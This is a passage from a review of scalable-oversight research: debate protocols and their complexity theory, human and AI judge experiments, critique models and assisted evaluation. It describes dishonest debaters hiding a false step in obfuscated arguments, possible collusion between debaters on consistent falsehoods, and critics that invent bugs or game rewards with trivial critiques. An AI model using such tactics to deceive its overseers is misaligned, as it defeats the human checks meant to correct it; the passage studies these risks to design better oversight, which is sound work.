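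Debaters can apply the same method to the judge's own procedure. Alice writes out what the judge would have done, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks that step. This leads to the main theorem, that the questions a judge can settle by reading some fixed multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. That class is like PSPACE, except that the judge also receives a limited set of hints for each input length. For a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough however hard the question is, but the upper bound depends on how complicated the judge's procedure is. If the procedure takes a circuit of n² gates, the bound is 43.

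Even 43 bits would be very few, but bits are a poor measure of a person's time, because someone who checks one step of a legal argument has to understand its terms, which may mean reading much of the rest. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list extending it to more realistic debaters as an open problem.

### Arguments that depend on too many details

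A protocol that saves the judge's time can still require too much work from the debaters. Suppose Alice supports a claim with 99 subclaims, each of those with 99 more, and each of those with another 99. The third level then has 970,299 claims, and Bob may have to examine them all to find a false one to show the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead lets Bob choose subclaims at random and restricts the kinds of argument Alice can make.

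In their example, a modelling assumption is justified if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed as supportive. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of her supportive papers at random. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported it, one false entry could have overturned the majority, and his chance might have been only 1 in 50. Li and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity, or ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Bob can object and Alice loses.

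When an argument has d levels, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of following a lie all the way down. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so repeating the debate 191 times would give him a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. The judge would check one claim each time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can question but not look inside. They therefore call the protocol instance-optimal. The proof counts every judgement that Bob or the judge checks, so it doesn't show that people must supply all of them.

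Repetition is risky if the judge makes mistakes. If one loss is enough to reject Alice's answer and the judge errs independently in 1% of debates, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate usually treat people's judgements as the definition of what is correct, which rules out such errors. The paper's own model has one error rate for checks that let a false claim through and another for people who carry out a check incorrectly.

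The four results measure different things, so it makes little sense to compare their numbers directly:

| Result | What it counts | How the count grows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem | All of the judge's work | As a fixed power of the question's length | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Human judgements in one debate | Constant, or with K² if people's answers vary | A person could have checked the whole argument |
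| Debate Query Complexity | Bits the judge reads | With log n | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Instance-optimal protocol | Judgements across repeated debates | With ρ^d | The argument does not hinge on a few subclaims |

### How many cases people have to decide

As in RLHF, a reward model can take over most of the judging. Irving and colleagues expect this model to need less data than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. This assumption does not indicate how much less data it would need.

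Researchers can check the reward model by showing the same debates to the model and to people, and counting how often the verdicts match. If they match in 180 debates out of 200, agreement is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The debates should come from the latest stage of training, in case the debaters have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Amplification can save human time in a similar way. As Irving and colleagues describe it, developers train one model to write subquestions as the human expert would, and another to combine the answers. The expert's examples also provide feedback on each step, whereas a debate's verdict applies to the whole debate and doesn't show which of the loser's statements was at fault.

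### Learning from a judge's verdicts

A proof that an honest debater can win does not show that training will produce one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the training process. In each round, a proposer answers a question, a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the correct answer. The paper measures how well they learn by counting the rounds in which the proposer's answer is wrong.

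Lechner and colleagues show that training can fail if the responder has the wrong goal. In one of their examples, the same question comes up every round. The proposer can use a decisive argument, which always leads the judge to the right answer, or a weak one, which lets the responder determine the verdict. In the worst case, the proposer always uses the decisive argument, and the responder loses every round whatever it does. A responder that agrees with everything is therefore as good as any other if researchers assess only worst-case losses. But if the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which has a 1 in 4 chance, an agreeable responder lets the proposer win every round, so the proposer never learns. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least 250. If researchers instead count only the losses the responder could have avoided, its best strategy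 is always to object, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

Even with this better goal, an adversarial debate is sometimes a poor use of the judge. In another example, the debaters already know the answer to every question except one. If they cooperate and use the verdicts to learn what they don't know, they make at most one mistake, whereas opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds. Opposed debaters also want to know which argument will win on each question, and what they learn about one question does not help with the next.

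These examples are artificial and do not show how often cooperation would help in practice. They also assume that both debaters want to find the right answer. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but warned that the agents could collude on consistent but false statements. Cooperation may therefore reduce the number of human verdicts needed only when developers already trust the debaters, whereas debate is mainly for cases where they do not.

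A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make in the worst case if they don't randomise and every verdict is correct. They prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each answer, and over a long run k wrong labels cause little more than k mistakes. If 1% of labels are wrong, the learner's error rate settles near 1%. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and d = 20, the debaters' error rate could be around 20%, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. In one simple case, cooperating debaters can keep their expected number of mistakes below nine if all verdicts are correct, but it is at least 150 if an average of 100 verdicts are wrong.

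Irving and colleagues suggest having several people judge each debate to reduce such errors. If three judges each err independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in only 2.8%. Using three judges triples the number of judgements and does not help with mistakes that all three share.

### How much data in the long run

In a 2022 post, *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton did not settle on a figure, but argued that the total amount of human data needed affects how developers should prevent mistakes. If they need a lot, they will have to delegate the work, which means choosing raters carefully, training them, checking their output and watching for people who introduce errors on purpose. One commenter cited Google, which employs thousands of professional raters to assess search results using a 200-page handbook. If developers need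 only a little data, they can examine every item closely and perhaps consult the public about it.

One reason to expect that little human data will be needed is that larger models learn from fewer examples. In the extreme case, a model could learn how people evaluate answers without any human labels, and developers would need only enough human data to make that evaluation its goal. One reason to expect a larger amount is that a reward conveys very little information. Models that learn simple video games from scratch by reinforcement learning need tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play them very well. Hilton also thought that a model that knew all about how it was evaluated might be more likely to exploit the process. Developers might therefore prefer to supervise each difficult task directly, which would take more data as models took on more specialised work.

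The figures come from the comments, where one commenter thought it reasonable to aim for an amount within a factor of 100 of what RLHF used, and later suggested a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton replied that recent RLHF projects had already used thousands of hours, so a hundredfold increase would mean hundreds of thousands. Even 100,000 hours would occupy about 50 people full-time for a year. Hilton thought it fairly likely that developers would be able to spend 1% or more of total training costs on alignment, which would pay for considerably more than a hundredfold increase. He was estimating what developers could afford in 2022, not how much data alignment requires.

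The commenters also disputed Hilton's description of outer alignment as a data-quality problem. Outer alignment means giving a model an objective that favours the behaviour its developers intend. Hilton argued that developers have solved outer alignment if the training data correctly favours aligned behaviour. One commenter replied that the right cosmic rays hitting a processor could also produce an aligned model, but that this does not make alignment a cosmic-ray problem. The commenter thought that a real solution has to work with data people can obtain, and that developers should choose the data and the learning method together. Hilton answered that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all use general-purpose objectives such as reinforcement learning, and would not work without good data.

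Another commenter pointed out that many different models can fit the same data equally well and then behave differently in new situations. Hilton agreed that good data does not guarantee good behaviour in those situations, but regarded this as a separate problem. His claim about outer alignment is largely true by definition, because once developers have fixed a general-purpose training objective, only the data is left to get right. Developers cannot use the claim to work out how many judgements to collect, since the same thousand judgements might be enough for one learning method and produce the wrong behaviour with another.

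## Judging a debate

Each verdict used in training comes from a person who reads two opposing cases and decides between them. Small choices about this task, such as whether the judge may ask questions and who speaks last, can affect the result. These choices may help explain why two experiments from 2022 found that debate did not help human judges, while later ones found that it did.

### The judge's task

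Michael and colleagues used a protocol with six steps:

1. The judge reads a question and two possible answers, and states how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing each other's.
3. The judge reads the statements, comments or asks a question, and states new probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn.
5. The judge either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
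6. The probabilities she gives when she ends the debate are her verdict.

The judge's screen shows the transcript next to a list of the passages the debaters have quoted, in the order they appear in the source. In a long debate, this helps her see how the passages fit together.

Later experiments changed most of these steps. A judge who can ask questions can point to a gap in an argument or press one debater on a weak point, but then every judge needs a new debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave people finished transcripts instead. Several people could then judge the same debate, and the researchers could combine their verdicts. Khan and colleagues tried both versions.

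The last speaker in a debate has an advantage. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove this for a simple model in which the debaters take turns revealing one fact each and the judge updates her belief after each fact. The last speaker can choose the fact that most damages the other side, and the opponent has no chance to answer it. Kovařík and Carey deal with this by choosing the first speaker at random. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the debaters alternate after their opening statements, but the judge sees both replies together because the dishonest debater often took longer to write, and the delay could have revealed who was lying.

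Length limits keep the judge dependent on the debaters. Without a limit, debaters arguing about a hidden story might reveal all of it, and the judge would know as much as they do. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so each round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn over three rounds, mainly to keep people's attention.

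A debate can also be too short. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if the answer depends on ten facts and each debater can reveal ten, either debater can show the judge all of them, and the true answer wins. With fewer turns, the true answer isn't guaranteed to win. The model assumes that the debaters never lie about a fact and that the judge draws the right conclusion from each one, so a real judge might need more turns.

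Asking for a probability instead of a bare choice shows how sure the judge is, provided she has a reason to be candid. Michael and colleagues scored judges with a formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times she continued the debate

Judges earned an hourly wage and competed only for a place on a leaderboard. Because the score is logarithmic, judges do best by stating their real belief. A judge who is 80% sure and says so can expect a score of about −0.72, before any penalty for length. If she claims to be 99% sure instead, she can expect about −1.34, because confident wrong answers are penalized so heavily. Answering 50% at the start and stopping there always scores −1. The average judge scored −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.24 with a human consultant and about −1.2 when GPT-4 argued. Judges would therefore have scored better on average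 by answering 50% at the start of every kind of session except debates between people.

Experimenters also have to tell judges what to reward. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, judges heavily penalise any lie they discover. Michael and colleagues asked their judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, because honest debaters sometimes say false things by mistake. Most judges still decided against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

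Letting the judge decide when to end the debate caused errors. Of the debates that judges got wrong, 25% ended after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. In another 8%, the judge changed her mind and ended the debate immediately, so neither debater could respond to her new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues instead fixed the number of rounds at three, as did Carro and colleagues.

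### Experiments with stories

The first two experiments gave judges the story as well as the arguments, but too little time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to pick up to three short quotations in support. They then recruited 194 judges, who had 90 seconds per question. Judges saw the story of about 5,000 words either alone, with the quotations for both answers, or with both the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit, and a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

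Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so nobody had pointed out where the false one went wrong. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the 16 best judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain. With quotations and no arguments, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When the researchers increased the incentive to abstain, judges were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with at most 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

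Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge in their experiment. Human judges were right 84% of the time in debates between people, compared with 74% in consultancy (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore come from who took part and how practised they were. Judges also varied a great deal, and the best two were right in all 36 debates between people that they judged.

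Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and found a difference of the same size, with people scoring 88% after debate and 78% after consultancy. Without help they scored 60%. The models wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. This made lying more effective in consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy because their skill helped them more when they were defending the wrong answer, whereas more persuasive debaters raised it because their skill helped the side with the right answer more.

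Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with people, who were the better debaters. When people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Neither difference was significant by itself. If the pattern holds for stronger models, debate will become more useful as they improve, but these experiments can't rule out a dishonest strategy that nobody has discovered yet.

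The results from 2022 and those from 2023 and 2024 conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the best quotations for each side and can look at the story, so there may have been little left for the arguments to add. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had neither story nor quotations, so the rise from 60% to 88% combines the effects of evidence and argument. The comparison with consultancy better shows what an opponent adds, because consultants could quote the story too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two human debaters combined, yet the consultants' judges did worse.

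The extra rounds in the later experiments may matter less than they appear to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Human judges may differ, particularly if they can use later rounds to ask questions. The debaters' skill and the time pressure on judges also changed between 2022 and 2023, and no experiment has varied all these factors separately.

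### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Judges of debates about real questions often already have an opinion, unlike judges of debates about fiction. Carro and colleagues therefore arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. If too many people gave the same answer, the researchers randomly dropped some of them to balance the groups.

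People then answered a question about a more specific claim, whose false version was written to fit the false general belief. Across the human experiments, 67% of people's specific answers matched their general belief, and accuracy before any debate averaged 48.5%.

Starting accuracy is low by design, so it is a poor guide to how well people would normally do on such topics. The design is meant to ensure that people start with enough wrong answers for debate to correct and enough right ones for a dishonest debater to overturn.

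In the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, because debate corrected 19 of the 92 participants and misled only four. Consultancy changed more people's answers, but it corrected 16 of 80 and misled 18, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even so, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

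Most of the improvement came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither rise was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. Even after debate, most people with a false general belief still answered the specific question incorrectly, which matters if developers want to use their verdicts as a training signal.

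The evidence that debate beats consultancy is also weaker than it first appears. The debate group improved significantly and the consultancy group did not, but that doesn't test whether the groups differ from each other. Their final accuracy differed by about nine percentage points, and a standard two-proportion test on those figures gives p ≈ 0.25. The result agrees with the story experiments but isn't strong evidence by itself.

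Another 89 people answered a question about a related claim instead of the one debated. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 47.9% among people with a false general belief and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% among those with a true one. Overall accuracy afterwards was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0), so this result does not establish that debate helps people answer related questions.

Across the pooled debate and deliberation conditions, keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but discarded more than 70% of the verdicts. A developer could use a filter like this to decide which judgements to train on, although one in four of these confident verdicts was still wrong.

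*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject on which people already held firm views. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims from a set of 121, for example about how well different masks work. GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and judges could question it. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

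Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was greatest for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 percentage points. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while it raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Judges were particularly vulnerable when they started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

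Debate also helped people judge slightly better how far to trust their own verdicts. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the probabilities judges gave after consultancy were less accurate than if they had said 50% every time.

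In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, sceptics were nearly as accurate at the start of the debates as people with mainstream beliefs (62.0% against 64.2%), so their general outlook had little effect on their answers to particular claims. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is a harder test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief, because people with true and false general beliefs started more than 40 points apart. But those beliefs concerned unfamiliar technologies, and few people can have been strongly attached to them. No experts checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote, whereas the COVID-19 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. However, the 896 sessions in the COVID-19 experiment came from only 68 people, so they provide less information than 896 independent judgements would.

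| Experiment | Accuracy beforehand or without arguments | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 74.8%, with story and quotations | 72.2% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50%, by judges' own estimates | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before debate, 61.4% before consultancy | 70.1% | 60.0% |
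| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before debate, 51.3% before consultancy | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The two highest scores after debate come from the experiments with hidden stories. In both, one debater could quote a passage that settled the question, and judges had no prior beliefs to revise.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, most of which gained little. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068), and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, which would explain why AI judges gained from debates about hidden stories but gained little from these.

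The researchers had to instruct AI judges to hold false beliefs. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected more of its mistakes, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have understood the debate but followed the first instruction.

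A model may judge more accurately than a person even if a debate doesn't make it more accurate. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with humanlike personas were 78.5% accurate after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people. Part of that difference may come from what the model already knew.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A person could read any of these debates in a few minutes, but a longer argument may contain a false step that neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after debates between people at OpenAI. A more careful judge doesn't solve it, because the honest debater can't find the flaw to show her.

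*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She could divide the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and say of each range that it contains no divisor. Of these claims, 999 are true, and Alice need not know which one is false. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its divisors, so he knows that Alice is wrong but not which claim is false. If he challenges one range at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim.

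Alice's argument would look the same if the number really were prime, but in this example the judge could run Bob's test herself. The problem arises when the judge cannot check Bob's good grounds for doubting the conclusion. If she decides for Alice whenever the challenged step holds up, a dishonest Alice will nearly always win. But if she decides against every long argument in which Bob claims there is a flaw he cannot locate, a dishonest Bob can defeat true arguments.

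In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the prime-number example, if Bob thinks one of the 1,000 claims is false but doesn't know which, he can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. Alice gains nothing by challenging a random claim, because it would be true 99.9% of the time. To show that Bob is substantially wrong about a particular claim, she would have to know something about it that he doesn't.

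The formal argument uses computational indistinguishability, which here means that no feasible calculation can tell the hidden false claim from the true ones. If Alice hides a flaw again at the next level, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims at each level. With 100 claims, that is 0.01 percentage points.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Bob needs about as much computing power as Alice, or she could hide a flaw that he cannot find. The judge must be right about the small claims that a debate finally reaches. The true answer must also have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps shift very slightly. The argument from 1,000 ranges is not stable, because one false claim overturns it. An honest Alice defending a real prime would therefore need a different argument, and some true answers may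 not have a stable one. The theorem concerns what debaters can compute, so it does not show that a person can follow a dispute over whether 99.9% is too high.

### Panels and quotations

Judges can also go wrong even when they can follow the argument. In a 369-person study in October 2026, Liu and colleagues found that presentation style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

One proposed remedy is to use several judges, in the hope that an argument that exploits one person's bias will not work on the others. Carro and colleagues tested this by reanalysing verdicts they had already collected. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. Under majority voting, the proportion of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.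 Both rises were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

Most of this improvement comes from debate, not voting. After reading a debate, the individuals in these groups became about 13 percentage points more accurate, and the groups became 19 points more accurate. Some extra gain from voting is expected. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below 50%. A rise in individual accuracy from below 50% to above it therefore produces a larger rise in group accuracy.

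Comparing groups with individuals after the debate is a better way to measure what voting adds. In the three conditions that supplied the judges, about 59% of individuals were right at that point, so majority voting added about four percentage points and weighted voting about seven. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote, close to the 62.5% the researchers found. These comparisons are rough because only 216 of the 324 people went into a group. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in just two more groups than simple voting, too few to show that it works better.

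Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. In a separate condition, small groups read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When individuals discussed the question with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

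Experiments with AI panels suggest why discussion can reduce accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were about three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer, whichever side was right. Forcing the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Models and personas varied together, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Enlarging panels from three to seven judges made no significant difference.

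These results favour a few people who vote separately over a group that talks until it agrees. They do not show that a panel resists manipulation, which was the original reason for proposing one. The debaters had fixed positions and, unlike debaters in training, could not learn what works on a panel.

Another remedy is to let debaters quote from a source, with software checking that each quotation is genuine. The most direct evidence comes from Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, in which quotations made people more accurate and arguments did not. The quotations can also be short. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new quotation per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges complained that it was hard to get more from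 it. This may be why its debates were less useful than those between people, but GPT-4 was also worse at answering its opponent, which could also explain the difference.

A genuine quotation can still mislead if the judge never sees the passage that contradicts it. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but only if they notice it and see why it matters. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence in the story.

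## Judging critiques and using one model to assess another

A debate judge has to follow two opposing cases. In a simpler arrangement, one model answers a question and another writes critiques, each pointing out a flaw in the answer. People decide whether each critique is true and important, and they rate the answer with the critiques in front of them. Both tasks rely on flaws being easier to check than to find. A programmer who might need an hour to find a bug can often confirm it in a minute once someone shows her the line.

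### How one assistant helps to train the next

In recursive reward modelling, people can rate answers with help from a critic, a model that points out flaws in those answers. People's judgements of the critiques train the critic, and the ratings they give with its help train the answering model. A critic trained on careless judgements will mislead the people who rate answers. If the critiques become too hard to judge, developers can train another model to criticise them, and people judge that model's output instead.

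*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares recursive reward modelling with a short debate in which one model answers, another objects, and a person judges only the objection. If the objection fails, the answer counts as good, so a weak critic lets bad answers through. In recursive reward modelling, the person still rates the answer herself and may notice a flaw that the critic missed.

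Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise part of a text and to criticise such summaries. Their training data for this task included 6,235 summaries, 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. They tested whether the critiques helped people, but did not train the model on the ratings people gave with the help of critiques.

### Rating a critique

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to make one specific point in each critique and to assign it one of four levels of severity, each about twice as serious as the one before. In a separate task, contractors decided whether critiques written by the model were helpful. A rater can combine these tasks in four steps:

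1. Mark the words that the critique objects to, or the part of the source that the answer leaves out.
2. Rate how serious the flaw would be if the critique were true: minor, medium, major or critical.
3. Check the critique against the source and decide whether it is true.
4. Rate the answer from 1 to 7, ignoring false critiques and including any flaw that the critic missed.

Rating severity before truth lets her spend most of her checking time on the critiques that could matter.

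Suppose the source is this short notice: "The council has closed the Mill Street bridge to vehicles for six months, after engineers found cracks on 3 March. Cars can take the ring road, which adds ten minutes. Buses will go past the quarry, which adds twenty. People on foot can still cross." The question is how the closure affects people who travel by bus or on foot. The model answers: "For six months, bus journeys will take twenty minutes longer and nobody will be able to walk across the bridge." A critic offers three critiques:

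| Critique | Severity if true | True? | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can still cross on foot. | Critical | Yes | Lowers it a lot |
| The answer doesn't say when engineers found the cracks. | Minor | Yes | Almost none |
| The answer exaggerates the delay, which the notice gives as ten minutes. | Major | No, ten minutes is the delay for cars | None |

The answer might deserve a 3, because the half about buses is right. A rater who believed the third critique would think both halves were wrong and might give the answer a 1. That critique is persuasive because the notice does mention a ten-minute delay. If raters approve such critiques, the critic learns to quote a matching phrase regardless of what the phrase refers to.

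The second critique does little harm here, but if developers reward every true critique equally, the critic may learn to produce only safe, trivial ones. In one sample that Saunders and colleagues published, the model wrote five different critiques of a summary about American human rights policy, all about the misspelling of "principles". Contractors marked three of them as helpful.

Ratings can also contradict the critiques. In another published sample, a contractor noted a critical error (the summary named the wrong parent) but still rated the summary 7 out of 7. Software can prompt the rater to reconsider in such cases.

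### Finding more flaws

In their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. In half of the sessions, contractors also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click. With the critiques, contractors found about 50% more flaws in only slightly more time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the ratings they gave averaged 4.9 rather than 5.6.

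Contractors might have found more flaws with help only because they accepted bad critiques. To check, the researchers asked the people who had hidden the flaws to review the contractors' critiques of those summaries. Contractors found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The share of valid critiques was similar, at 71% with help and 73% without.

With help, the contractors wrote more critiques in total, so they also wrote more invalid ones. They made 0.96 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.62 without. These figures and the shares above imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Whether the help improves a training signal therefore depends on how much an invalid critique distorts the rating.

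Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more direct test, in which people chose the better of two answers and their choices were compared with the combined verdict of five people. Critiques written by people significantly improved these choices, but those written by the model produced only a small improvement, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers also found signs that the model could detect flaws without explaining them, and people can check only the flaws that a critic describes. When they paired honest summaries with misleading ones, the model's direct estimate of whether a summary was flawed identified the honest one more reliably than a score based on the model's critiques.

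Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of that data was not code.

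But the critics also invented bugs, which could lead a person to reject correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so people in these teams helped mainly by filtering out false critiques.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger trial, in which AI reviews accompanied human ones at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. In a survey with more than 5,800 responses, authors and members of the reviewing committees rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. Reviewers said the AI reviews raised points that people would have struggled to catch, but missed others that people would probably have caught. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, not how many of the criticisms were true. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, and they also had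 a stake in what the reviews said.

### Advice from an unreliable assistant

People can also question a model directly and decide what to believe. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a form of sandwiching. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a story of around 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. They could ask a chatbot for help, but it was often wrong.

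| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, and closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. However, each human result comes from only four people. The researchers hired five for each task but excluded one from each group who did better unaided than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it.

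The chatbot made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers and kept only those with the highest possible confidence, 19% were still wrong. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard to check.

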